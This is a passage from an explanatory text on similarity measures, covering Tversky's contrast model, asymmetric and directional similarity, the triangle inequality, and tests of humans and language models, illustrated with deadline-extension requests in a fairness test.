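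When we earlier counted every possible class as a property and every pair came out at one third, we were computing Jaccard similarity without choosing which features to count.

The table gives all three for the requests, with each fact counted as 1. For comparison, it includes a contrast model with *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2.

| Comparison | Jaccard | Dice | Containment | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
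| Request 1 to request 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Request 2 to request 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Request 3 to request 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Request 2 to request 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Requests 1 and 3, either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Request 1 to itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Request 2 to itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under containment, request 1 has a similarity score of 1 to request 2, because everything in request 1 is also in request 2. Request 2 scores only 0.5 against request 1, which lacks the clean record. Containment is useful for checking whether the second applicant has at least as good a case as the first, but a score of 1 does not mean the two requests are the same.

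In the contrast model, request 2 is more similar to itself than request 1 is to itself, because it has more features. Ratio models give any case with at least one feature a similarity of 1 to itself. A request that cites neither fact gives 0 divided by 0 when compared with itself, so the tester has to decide separately how to score it.

Subtracting each similarity from 1 turns it into something like a distance. The Jaccard distances between requests 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The first two add up to the third, so the triangle inequality holds here, as it does for Jaccard distances between any three sets. The Dice distances are 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The first two add up to only 2/3, so Dice distance violates the triangle inequality.

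Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, because if *J* is the Jaccard similarity, Dice is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), which rises whenever *J* does. As with cosine similarity and the angle, the choice between them matters only when the numerical distance limits how differently the assistant may treat two people.

### Predicting ratings from lists of features

Tversky tested whether feature lists could predict similarity. He had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, including a bus, a sled and an elevator, on a scale from 1 to 20. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to write down its features. They listed 324 different features, of which 224 applied to only one vehicle each. The number per vehicle ranged from 21 for the sled to 71 for the airplane.

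Tversky first counted the features of each pair of vehicles. The number of shared features had a correlation of .68 with the pair's rated similarity, and the number of distinctive features had a correlation of −.36. Together, the two counts had a correlation of .72. He then took account of how many people had mentioned each feature, and discounted shared features that many vehicles had. The correlations rose in size to .84 for shared features, −.64 for distinctive features, and .87 for the two together.

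That is a good result for a measure built without using the ratings. But half a minute more or less of listing time could have changed the feature sets, and Tversky warned that people may mention a feature because it is easy to name rather than because it affects similarity much. When he instead chose the saliences to fit the ratings, the correlation rose to .94, though the fitting guaranteed part of that gain.

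The deadline office could reasonably start with a plain count of shared reasons, but weighting the reasons is worth the extra work. If nearly every letter mentions being busy, sharing that reason makes two letters only slightly more alike.

### More similar and also more different

The more similar of two pairs is usually also the less different one. When Tversky collected ratings of similarity and of difference for 21 pairs of countries, the two correlated at −.98.

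But he also found an exception to the rule. He made 20 sets, each with one pair of countries that his Israeli students knew well and one pair that they knew less well. Thirty students chose the more similar pair in each set, and another 30 chose the more different pair. If difference were the opposite of similarity, the percentages of the two groups choosing the well-known pair should add up to 100, but the average sum was 113.5. In one set, 67 percent of the first group chose West and East Germany as more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70 percent of the second group chose the two Germanys as more different.

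Tversky's explanation is that people attend more to common features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference. For example, suppose two long letters have six reasons in common and four that appear in only one of them, while two short letters have two in common and one distinctive. If someone judging similarity counts each common reason twice and subtracts the distinctive ones, the long letters score 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 and the short ones 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If someone judging difference counts the distinctive reasons and subtracts half the number of common ones, the long letters score 4 − 3 = 1 and the short ones 1 − 1 = 0, so the long letters are judged both more similar and more different than the short ones.

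A ratio model cannot reproduce this if it defines distance as one minus similarity, because its rankings by similarity and by distance are then exact opposites. A tester who asks officials for ratings has to decide whether to ask how similar the requests are or how different they are. Asking how different they are will draw attention to whatever sets two applicants apart, which probably matters most when some letters are much more detailed than others.

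### Where the features come from

All these numbers depend on feature lists that somebody has to write. Suppose a second official splits "hospital stay" into "was ill" and "was admitted to a hospital." The letters have not changed, but requests 1 and 2 now share two features out of three, while requests 2 and 3 share one out of three. Their Jaccard similarities, which were tied at 1/2, become 2/3 and 1/3. Giving each half of the split feature a salience of 1/2 would restore the tie, but only someone who already thinks the illness should count once would know to do that.

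A deeper version of this worry is that deciding whether two things share a feature already requires a judgment of similarity. Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, describe Tversky's account as reducing similarity to identity, because two things share a feature when a feature of one is identical to a feature of the other. But an official deciding whether a night in the emergency room is the same feature as two weeks on a ward has to judge how alike the two are. *On the similarity of features* (1988) criticizes Tversky on this ground, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the features in advance or independently of context. Poth (2023), in *Same but Different*, sets out the resulting circularity: if features define similarity, similarity cannot also define the features.

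Tversky had already answered part of this. He assumed that people know a great deal about any object and, when they face a task, "extract and compile" a short list of relevant features from what they know. His theory starts from that list. He accepted that an experiment on his assumptions also tests the experimenter's choice of features, so if the predictions fail, either the assumptions or the choice of features could be wrong. Poth objects that the theory leaves out how people make the list, which is much of what a theory of similarity ought to explain.

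Decock and Douven are more favorable to measuring likeness by features, because a list of features chosen for a purpose provides the frame of reference that Goodman demanded for every claim of similarity. They concede that Tversky's experiments made choosing the features look easier than it is, because the relevant ones were obvious and artificially precise, as in his stylized drawings of faces. They also defend a revised geometric account by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which context determines which spaces apply and can rescale distances within them. The need to choose the respects in which cases are compared is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer features to distances.

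Poth tries to avoid this circularity by using probability. She proposes that a rational judge picks features relative to a contrast class, the set of things that the objects might be confused with or sorted among. The judge prefers features that are rare and that vary a lot across contexts, because those carry the most information. This is a sensible account of how to recognize things, but it would be a poor rule for a fairness test, where a rare and informative feature can be irrelevant. For example, if one letter in a thousand is in green ink, two green letters are easy to pick out, but the ink should not count toward their similarity.

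Another approach is to accept the circularity and infer the features from similarity ratings. *Clustering Using the Contrast Model* (Navarro and Lee, 2001) presents an algorithm that finds a set of features that would produce the ratings. This can reveal respects that officials use without mentioning them, but it cannot justify those respects, because features recovered from biased ratings will include whatever caused the bias.

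The objection is more serious for a psychological theory than for a test. A tester doesn't need to explain where the concept of a hospital stay comes from, and can take the list of features from the office's policy or from people with different interests in the outcome. The tester still has to judge likeness, but the judgments are smaller and easier to check. Two officials who disagree about whether a night in the emergency room counts as a hospital stay can write down a ruling, which is much harder to do when they disagree about whether the similarity of two whole letters is a 6 or an 8. It is still worth having two people write the list separately, because if the most similar pairs change from one list to the other, the test's results depend on who wrote the list.

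### Combining features with quantities

Feature sets look ill suited to anything that comes in degrees. Poth objects that a feature is either present or absent, while an apple can be more or less red. Tversky partly solved this by representing a quantity as nested sets of features. A loud tone, for example, has all the features of a quieter one and some more. Similarly, a request that is three days late has the features "at least one day late," "at least two days late" and "at least three days late."

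When each day of lateness counts as a separate feature, Jaccard similarity gives a two-day difference less weight if both requests are very late. Requests that are one and three days late share one feature out of three, for a similarity of 0.33. Requests that are 41 and 43 days late share 41 out of 43, for a similarity of 0.95. Officials may well see lateness this way, and the tester does not have to adjust the scale by hand to reflect it. But the day features also add up to 43 entries to a list that may otherwise have two, so lateness will far outweigh the reasons unless the tester gives each day a small salience.

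The psychologists Navarro and Lee, in *Combining Dimensions and Features in Similarity-Based Representations*, put the two kinds of description in one formula. They add up the weights of the features that two items share, subtract the distance between the items on whatever quantities apply, and add a constant:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = (sum of the weights of shared features) − *d*(*a*, *b*) + *c*

Suppose requests 1, 2 and 3 arrived three, eight and four days late, each shared ground has a weight of 1, each day of difference subtracts 0.1, and *c* is 0. Requests 1 and 2 then score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, requests 2 and 3 score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and requests 1 and 3 score 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The difference in days breaks the tie between the first two pairs, but its weight is too small to make requests 1 and 3 look alike.

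Navarro and Lee tried the formula on older ratings of how similar the numbers 0 to 9 are as abstract concepts. A map with two dimensions explained 78.6 percent of the variance but missed obvious patterns, such as people finding 7 more similar to 8 than to 9. A list of eight features explained 90.9 percent, but five of them were clumsy ways of expressing size, such as "6, 7, 8 or 9." A combined form with one dimension and four features explained 90.0 percent. The dimension put the numbers almost in order of size, and the features were powers of two, multiples of three, even numbers and powers of three. Navarro and Lee presented this as a first test, and it used only one small set of ratings. Still, most applications to an office contain both reasons and amounts, and the combined form can represent reasons as features and amounts as dimensions.

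Their formula leaves out distinctive features, and other work by the same pair suggests caution about doing so. In the contrast model, every feature raises similarity when two things share it and lowers it when only one has it. Navarro and Lee, in *Commonalities and Distinctions in Featural Stimulus Representations*, compared four feature models on ratings of 16 nations. The ratings clearly reflected both common and distinctive features, but the contrast model did not seem able to express the pattern properly. *Common and distinctive features in stimulus representation* describes a modified version in which each feature can either raise similarity when shared or lower it when not shared, but not both. A forged certificate might be a feature that only lowers similarity. A request with one differs sharply from a request without one, but two forgers with unrelated excuses may not be alike in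 any way that the office cares about.

### Learning the features

Writing feature lists by hand for a million letters would take too long, so it would help if a program could learn them. This is difficult because neural networks learn by making many tiny adjustments to their numbers, whereas a feature is either in a set or not. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) presents a way to combine gradual learning with feature sets.

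They represent each object as a list of numbers, as an embedding does, and each feature as another list of the same length. The program multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. If the total is positive, the object has the feature, and the size of the total measures how much of it. For our requests, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give the same sets we started with. Request 1, at (1, 0), gets 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so it has the feature "hospital stay" but not "first late filing". The program then applies the contrast model, and training adjusts the features and the three weights along with the rest of the network.

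The researchers used this feature-based measure to replace network layers that normally compare an input with stored examples only by multiplying and adding. On NABirds, a set of bird photographs, they kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only a new final layer. The feature-based layer identified 44.9 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 36.0 percent for an ordinary layer, but it also had more parameters. When they retrained the entire network, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 83.7 percent compared with 83.6 percent.

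They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a standard collection of text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. When the model was trained from scratch and its word embeddings were also used as the stored examples, the feature version reduced perplexity from 136.04 to 125.86 with 34.8 percent fewer parameters. When they started from OpenAI's pretrained weights instead, the ordinary layer did better, at 19.99 against 20.46. The feature figures are the best of many settings, compared with a single baseline figure, and the larger experiments have no error bars. It is therefore hard to know how much of the smaller differences would remain if the experiments were repeated.

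In a bird network whose weights were tracked, *α* ended up larger than *β*, so the distinctive features of the photograph counted more than those of the stored example, which fits Tversky's psychology. But these experiments measured how well the networks did their tasks, and none checked whether the learned similarities agree with people's. The objection about where features come from also applies in a new form, because the training task now determines them. Features learned for predicting words need not separate a valid excuse from an invalid one, so a tester would have to find out what each feature responds to before relying on it.

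In *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, Albayrakoglu (2026) describes a simpler method that involves no learning. It represents each text as the set of its distinct words, reduced to their dictionary forms and without very common words. To compare a target text *T* with a text *R*, given a third text *C*, it removes from both *T* and *R* any words that *R* and *C* share, then computes the cosine similarity of what is left.

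The third text could be the office's blank form. Suppose every request repeats the form's words "extend" and "deadline," request 1 adds "hospital," request 3 adds "first," and request 2 adds both. The ordinary cosine similarity of requests 1 and 3 is 0.67, but it falls to 0 when we remove the form's words, because the two requests share no others. For requests 1 and 2 it falls from 0.87 to 0.71, the same value we got when we chose the two coordinates by hand.

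The third text can also be another candidate for comparison. In Albayrakoglu's example, where letters stand in for words, two sources tie as the closest match to a target, each with a similarity of 0.375. One of them shares two of its three matching letters with a third source, and its similarity drops to 0.313 after averaging over the possible third texts, while the other's rises to 0.386. Scores can change when the texts swap roles, as in Tversky's model, but here the change comes from removing different words rather than from weighting the two sides differently.

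Albayrakoglu has demonstrated the method only on made-up sets of letters, and recommends reading the scores as rankings. The method compares words rather than meanings, so it does not match "ill" with "sick". A text has no score if all its words also appear in the third text, as happens when we compare request 1 with request 3 after removing request 2. Albayrakoglu also recommends texts of at least several hundred words, which is longer than most people's explanations for a late form.

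## Checking whether similarity is the same in both directions

A distance measure gives requests 1 and 2 the same score in either order. Under the contrast model, however, request 1 scored 0.8 against request 2, but request 2 scored only 0.2 against request 1. A tester who collects similarity scores from officials or a language model can check for such a difference by asking both "How similar is *a* to *b*?" and "How similar is *b* to *a*?" and comparing the answers.

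The ratings for the two directions will often differ by accident, as they would if someone guessed, so the average size of the gap is weak evidence that similarity depends on direction. A better test is to predict, before collecting any ratings, which direction should score higher for each pair, then subtract the ratings in that order and check whether the average difference is reliably above zero. Accidental differences tend to cancel out over many pairs, leaving the systematic ones.

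### Predicting the direction

Swapping *a* and *b* in the contrast model leaves the common features alone and exchanges the weights on the two sets of distinctive features. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

*S*(*a*, *b*) − *S*(*b*, *a*) = (*α* − *β*) × (*f*(*B* − *A*) − *f*(*A* − *B*))

If saliences add up, the second bracket equals *f*(*B*) − *f*(*A*), the difference in overall salience between the two cases.

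Tversky expected *α* to be larger than *β* because people focus on the subject of a comparison. He called this the focusing hypothesis. It implies that the less salient case is more similar to the more salient one than the more salient one is to it. For requests 1 and 2, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the two scores differ by (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.6. Requests 1 and 3 are equally salient, so their scores are the same in both directions even though they share nothing. The scores are also the same if *α* equals *β*, which Tversky expected when the question is how similar two things are to each other.

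The hypothesis fits how people talk. They say that a son resembles his father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but they seldom say the reverse.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky started with 21 pairs of countries in which one seemed more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. A group of 69 Israeli students largely agreed with him about which country was more prominent. Another 69 chose between two ways of wording each comparison. For all 21 pairs, most of them made the less prominent country the subject. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

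Because people may find a phrase natural without judging the two things more alike, Tversky also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of the pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. The groups saw each pair in opposite orders. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country was the subject, a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. When two smaller groups rated how different the countries were, the pattern reversed, as the contrast model predicts, with higher ratings when the more prominent country was the subject. Tversky found the same asymmetry in similarity ratings for 16 pairs of drawn figures, in which one figure was either better formed or more complex than the other.

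He and Yoav Cohen also tested how often people confuse letters, without asking them about similarity. Thirty-two people saw two block letters in quick succession, each for about a thousandth of a second, and pressed a key to show whether they thought the letters were identical. One letter, which they knew in advance, served as the standard. In 19 pairs, one letter contained the other, as E contains F. People mistook the smaller letter for the larger standard 17.1 percent of the time, and the larger letter for the smaller standard 12.4 percent of the time. This experiment is the closest to requests 1 and 2, because request 2 contains everything in request 1.

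In a 1957 study by Rothkopf, which Tversky reanalyzed, 598 people judged whether two Morse code signals were the same. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, they answered "same" more often when the shorter signal came first. The reverse was true in 181, and 38 were tied. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, and 4.7 when one signal contained the other. This supports the focusing hypothesis less strongly than the letter experiment does, because nothing in the task made either signal the subject, and Tversky inferred from these same results that people compare the first signal with the second.

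The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found a similar pattern with prototypes, the standard examples of a category. People preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103." She also fixed one item at the center of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at the distance that felt right. They put it closer when the fixed item was a prototype, such as a pure red or a vertical line, than when it was a variant. Rosch attributed this to the special role of prototypes in thought. Tversky's broader account predicts an asymmetry between any two things of unequal salience, including two distorted versions of the same shape. In a deadline office, a plain hospital stay might be the prototype and an unusual illness the variant.

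### Failures to repeat the rating result

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend the work on countries but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students rated pairs of animals and countries on a 9-point scale, including five of Tversky's country pairs. In the second, 261 students rated the similarity or difference of 30 varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk. Neither experiment showed a reliable asymmetry. The third used 12 pairs in which one item was clearly more prominent, and each person answered both questions about a pair, one straight after the other.

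| Pairs | Less prominent item as subject | More prominent item as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, first experiment | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Countries, first experiment | 5.48 | 5.39 |
| Varied pairs, second experiment | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| Selected pairs, third experiment | 4.22 | 3.97 |

(The first two rows are from students who rated only animals and countries, and the third is from students who gave ratings without also listing features.)

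Only the third experiment showed the predicted asymmetry in ratings, in nine of the 12 pairs. This share is similar to Tversky's 15 of 21. But participants were asked the same question twice in a row with the names swapped, which hints that the answers should differ. Aguilar and Medin then repeated a 1996 experiment in which Catrambone and two colleagues had found small asymmetries for countries. Using the same materials, they found a difference of less than a tenth of a point, which was not reliable.

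When students listed the features that came to mind as they rated similarity, they named more distinctive features of the subject than of the referent in 23 of 29 pairs, as the focusing hypothesis predicts. So people seem to attend more to the subject, but this barely changes their ratings. Prominence was also hard to measure consistently. Tversky's two measures of it agreed almost perfectly, but the same two measures were only weakly related in Aguilar and Medin's second experiment.

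These results don't cast doubt on the letter and Morse experiments, which measured mistakes rather than opinions. But an office that collects ratings can more realistically expect a gap of a quarter of a point on a 9-point scale than a large one.

The order can matter more when the first item suggests how to read the second. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated whether two pairs of words have the same relation, with about 50 ratings in each order. Someone who sees "angry : smile" and then "exhausted : run" may think that angry people don't want to smile and exhausted people don't want to run. Someone who sees "exhausted : run" first may think that running makes people exhausted, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't make people angry. Ratings of some comparisons changed significantly with the order. Likewise, an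 official may read request 2 as a letter about illness after reading request 1, but as a letter about a clean record after reading request 3.

### Explanations that keep similarity symmetric

A bias toward one answer can make errors more common in one direction than the other, even when similarity is the same in both. Suppose a clerk must label each letter as type 1 or type 2. Each type has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, but the clerk's bias toward label 2 is three times as strong as the bias toward label 1. In a standard model of such choices, the probability of a label is its similarity to the letter times the clerk's bias toward it, divided by the sum of these products for all labels. The clerk would then mislabel a type 1 letter with a probability of 1.5 / (1 + 1.5), or 60 percent, and a type 2 letter with a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 3), or 14 percent.

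Tversky designed the letter experiment to avoid this problem. Participants answered only "same" or "different," so they could not favor the name of a particular letter.

A broader version of the bias explanation covers ratings too. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a model by Holman, later reviewed by Nosofsky, that adds to a symmetric similarity one bias for the item in first position and another for the item in second. Tversky's model is a close relative. When saliences add up, the contrast model is the same as:

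*S*(*a*, *b*) = (*θ* + *α* + *β*) *f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − *αf*(*A*) − *βf*(*B*)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on one case alone. So we cannot tell from ratings that fit this form whether people have a directional sense of likeness or a symmetric one plus a bias for each case. But we can check whether ratings fit the form. Call the asymmetry of a pair the score in one direction minus the score in the other. If the ratings fit, the asymmetry from *a* to *c* must equal the asymmetry from *a* to *b* plus that from *b* to *c*. For example, the asymmetry is 0.6 from request 1 to request 2, −0.6 from request 2 to request 3, and 0 from request 1 to request 3. If ratings fail this check by more than their noise allows, adding a fixed bias for each case cannot explain them.

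Johannesson's model multiplies a symmetric similarity by the referent's prominence and divides it by the subject's. Six people rated the similarity of pairs drawn from nine countries, in both orders. The model's average error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a model that averaged the two directions. Much of that improvement comes from having extra adjustable parameters. When Johannesson fitted the models with some of the 72 ratings left out, the advantage held only if about 15 or fewer were missing.

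Another way to rescue distance comes from the psychologist Carol Krumhansl, who proposed in 1978 that crowding makes things seem less alike, perhaps because people draw finer distinctions where there are many similar items. Her distance-density model adds a term for the crowding around each case:

*d*′(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) + *αD*(*x*) + *βD*(*y*)

Here *D* measures density, for example the number of other cases within a given radius. If people focus on the subject, *α* is again larger than *β*, and the distance from a crowded case to an isolated one is greater than the distance in the other direction.

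In the deadline office, this predicts the opposite of the contrast model. Of the office's last 100 requests, 40 cited only a hospital stay and 10 cited both grounds, so we can set the density at request 1 to 0.4 and at request 2 to 0.1. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the distance from request 1 to request 2 is 1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.45, and the distance back is 1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3, so request 1 is less similar to request 2 than request 2 is to request 1.

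Krumhansl supported the model by reanalyzing earlier data, including Rothkopf's Morse code results, where pairs with large asymmetries also differed in density. But Tversky had attributed the same asymmetries to signal length. Corter pointed out that density in such data is correlated with other properties, such as how typical an item is or how many features it shares with others, so reanalysis cannot show which one is responsible. Appelman and Mayzner analyzed letter identification and found that asymmetries were related to density, but in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

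Corter therefore changed the density directly. In his first experiment, 51 students in two groups rated the similarity of ellipses. Both groups saw the same nine ellipses, but the first group also saw three near-copies of one of them, and the second group saw three near-copies of a different one. The model predicts that an ellipse surrounded by near-copies will seem less similar to the rest. The ratings showed no such effect. Two more rating experiments, and two in which people told letters or shapes apart, also found no effect of density. Density did have an effect in a sixth experiment, in which people had to name what they saw. Corter concluded that density affects which label people choose rather than similarity itself.

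Another reason for fairness testers to leave density out is that, like Mahalanobis distance, it would make the similarity between two applicants depend on what other people had written.

### Language models rating both orders

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, on Tversky's 21 country pairs. The study used three wordings of the question and four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's answers are) with each model, making 96 combinations. A combination counted as human-like if pairs scored reliably higher with the less prominent country first when each order had its own prompt, but showed no reliable difference between orders when a single prompt asked about both.

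Nine of the 96 combinations passed, and most showed no significant asymmetry. Even nine may overstate the effect, because with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, about five of 96 combinations would meet the first condition by chance. Also, three of the eight passing combinations that the paper lists used the wording "how similar are" one country "and" the other. That wording has no subject or referent, so the focusing hypothesis predicts no asymmetry for it.

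The second condition is also doubtful as a standard of human likeness. Uprety and colleagues assumed that most people would give identical scores if they saw both orders together, but Aguilar and Medin found rating asymmetries only when people did see them together.

*PairBench* (Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on models that accept images. The models scored the similarity of two images, or of an image and a caption, from 1 to 10 in both orders. Most did not give exactly symmetric scores, so the researchers counted how often the two scores were within one point of each other. Averaged over four data sets, the figure ranged from about 75 to 95 percent for the ten models they highlighted, with GPT-4o at 91.5 percent. The highest figure, for InternVL2.5-8B, is inflated because that model could take an image only at the start of a prompt, which automatically made its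 image-caption scores symmetric.

Feizi and colleagues measured only the size of the gap between the two orders, so their figures show how much the order changed the scores but not whether scores were higher when the more salient item was the referent. For most tests the instability is the more pressing problem, because a pair whose score moves from 6 to 8 when the order changes can cross a cutoff for "alike."

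Newer models may be less sensitive to where a change appears in a document. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on pairs of documents that differed in one sentence. They varied the position of the changed sentence, but not the order of the documents. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalized an early change more than a late one, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points out of 100. For the other models, the bias was at most about one point when the sentence appeared in its original surrounding text.

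Aksoy and colleagues also had Gemma compare documents with themselves, a check worth copying when testing direction. With three of their four prompts, more than 99 percent of these comparisons scored 100. With the fourth, the model broke each document into short statements and a program computed the Jaccard similarity of the two lists. Identical documents averaged only 58, because the model often extracted different statements from the same text each time. Swapping the order under that prompt would therefore produce many differences that are not evidence of asymmetry. Scoring each pair several times in the same order shows how large a gap to expect from noise alone.

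### Getting a direction out of embeddings

Cosine similarity and the other geometric measures described earlier give the same number in both directions. Several researchers have tried to recover a direction from embeddings anyway.

*Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) proposes training a program to recognize words from their embeddings and measuring similarity by its errors. The similarity of one word to another is the probability that the program mistakes the first for the second, which may differ from the probability of the reverse mistake. However, a program that favors certain labels would produce asymmetries even if the words were equally similar in both directions.

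Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, compared embeddings with word associations, in which people see a cue and say what it brings to mind. Their measure is:

log *P*(*b* | *a*) − log *P*(*a* | *b*)

The asymmetry score is positive if *a* brings *b* to mind more often than *b* brings *a* to mind. In the largest of the three collections, when one thing was a kind of the other, the specific word brought the general one to mind much more often than the reverse, while opposites brought each other to mind almost equally often. To get the same probabilities from BERT, an early language model, the researchers took Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both words, hid one, and recorded the probability BERT assigned to it. BERT matched human asymmetries well, though it did poorly on the usual tests of word similarity. But bringing something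 to mind is a loose kind of likeness. "Hospital" suggests "nurse," and that kind of association would not help an office decide whether two excuses are alike.

Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, stayed closer to Tversky by representing each case as a set of points. They had ChatGPT write 50 phrases about each country and turned every phrase into an embedding with BERT. To get the distance from country *X* to country *Y*, they found the nearest *Y* phrase for each *X* phrase and took the largest of those distances:

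*d*(*X*, *Y*) = max over *x* in *X* of (min over *y* in *Y* of *d*(*x*, *y*))

Mathematicians call this a directed Hausdorff distance. From request 1 to request 2 it is 0, because the only ground in request 1 also appears in request 2. From request 2 to request 1 it is the distance between "first late filing" and "hospital stay," which is well above 0. The direction therefore agrees with the contrast model and with containment. (The paper's own example, about dogs and animals, has the two directions swapped.)

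Kaushik and Thompson compared the measure with ratings from 198 people, who judged 167 pairs of countries in both orders. The measure predicted the asymmetries better than an earlier method based on association probabilities, but the match depended on what ChatGPT was asked for. Phrases about everything great about a country predicted asymmetries best, while general descriptions predicted overall similarity best. Each ordered pair had only about 11 ratings, so the difference between the two directions is very noisy. Because the formula takes a maximum, one odd phrase can set the distance for a whole case.

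The network layers that Doumbouya and colleagues built on the contrast model do not use the maximum, and the similarity they compute is directional whenever training gives *α* and *β* different values.

### Averaging the two orders or keeping the direction

How a tester should handle an asymmetry depends on its cause. Swapping the names in "How similar is *a* to *b*?" changes both which case comes first and which is the subject. To separate the two effects, the tester can show the letters in both orders and, for each order, ask the question with each letter as the subject, which makes four versions. If the scores change with the order of the letters, the asymmetry is an accident of presentation. If they change with the subject but the effect disappears when the question is "How similar are these two requests to each other?", the asymmetry comes from the wording. In both cases the tester should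 average the versions. For the contrast model, averaging the two directions is the same as giving both sets of distinctive features the weight (*α* + *β*) / 2.

When one case contains the other, averaging throws away something useful. For requests 1 and 2, the containment scores of 1 and 0.5 average 0.75. Two letters with four reasons each, three of them in common, score 0.75 in both directions and have the same average. Yet neither of those letters covers the other, while request 2 covers request 1, which is a reason to treat it at least as well. (The extra fact has to help the applicant. A letter that adds a forged certificate also contains the letter without one.)

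The direction should then come from comparing the lists of grounds, not from which order got the higher rating. Rating asymmetries are small and hard to reproduce. They also depend on salience, and a long or memorable letter can be salient without giving any more reasons to extend the deadline.

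## Checking whether likeness carries over along a chain of cases

If a tester places requests 1 and 3 close to request 2, the triangle inequality limits how far apart 1 and 3 can be. Checking whether people's judgments respect this limit is harder than checking symmetry, because it requires adding distances and most ratings don't have a meaningful zero.

### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky illustrated the problem in 1977 with an example based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbors in the Caribbean, and Cuba was then similar to Russia because of their politics. But Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Cuba resembled each of them in a different respect, and they shared neither location nor politics. Cuba is the middle case here, like request 2 in the deadline office.

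The example shows that likeness is not transitive, since *a* can be like *b*, and *b* like *c*, without *a* being like *c*. Distances allow this too. If three towns lie in a row, each 30 miles from the next, and "near" means within 40 miles, the middle town is near both of the others, but they are not near each other. The triangle inequality requires only that the distance from *a* to *c* be no more than the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*. Under city-block distance, our requests are exactly at this limit, with distances of 1, 1 and 2.

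The example breaks the triangle inequality only if the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia is greater than the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Cuba plus that between Cuba and Russia. Tversky thought the example suggested this, but he had no ratings to show it. He called symmetry "apparently false" but the triangle inequality only "hardly compelling."

### Why ratings alone cannot refute the inequality

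Suppose officials rate the difference between requests 1 and 2 as 2, between requests 2 and 3 as 2, and between requests 1 and 3 as 8. These ratings appear to break the rule, because 2 + 2 is less than 8, but adding 4 to each gives 6, 6 and 12, which satisfy it. Adding a large enough constant always restores the rule, as it did for the one-minus-cosine figures, because the sum of the two short distances gains the constant twice and the long distance gains it only once. The smallest constant that works is the long distance minus the sum of the two short ones.

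We can add a constant to every rating because the number at the bottom of a rating scale is arbitrary. Corter points out that some examples would need a constant that is quite large compared with the ratings, which makes the triangle inequality less plausible as a claim about psychology. In our example, a copy of request 1 with one typo corrected might get a difference rating of 1. Adding the constant would put it 5 units from the original, almost as far away as request 2.

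If we know only the order of the ratings, the inequality is even harder to rule out. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, studied experiments in which people say which of two items is more like a third. They show that if such judgments are consistent with a symmetric measure, they are also consistent with a metric. We can see why by replacing every difference *D* above zero with 1 + *D*/(1 + *D*). This keeps the order but puts the new distances between 1 and 2, so any two add up to more than the third. Our ratings of 2, 2 and 8 become 1.67, 1.67 and 1.89.

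The order of the ratings can still rule out stricter kinds of distance. Some offices sort requests into a tree of categories and subcategories and measure likeness by how far up the tree two requests first meet. Among any three requests, the two largest distances must then be equal. Our three requests break this rule because requests 1 and 3 are further apart than either other pair. An office using such a tree has to file request 2 under illness or under clean records, and either choice hides its likeness to one of the other two requests.

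### Adding a second assumption

Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, got a testable prediction by combining the triangle inequality with segmental additivity. Segmental additivity means that if *b* lies between *a* and *c* on a line, the distance from *a* to *c* equals the distance from *a* to *b* plus the distance from *b* to *c*. Euclidean and city-block distance both satisfy this assumption. It also rules out adding a constant to every distance, because the two short distances would then add up to more than the long one.

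Four new requests show how the two assumptions work together.

| Request | Days late | Extra days wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 2 |

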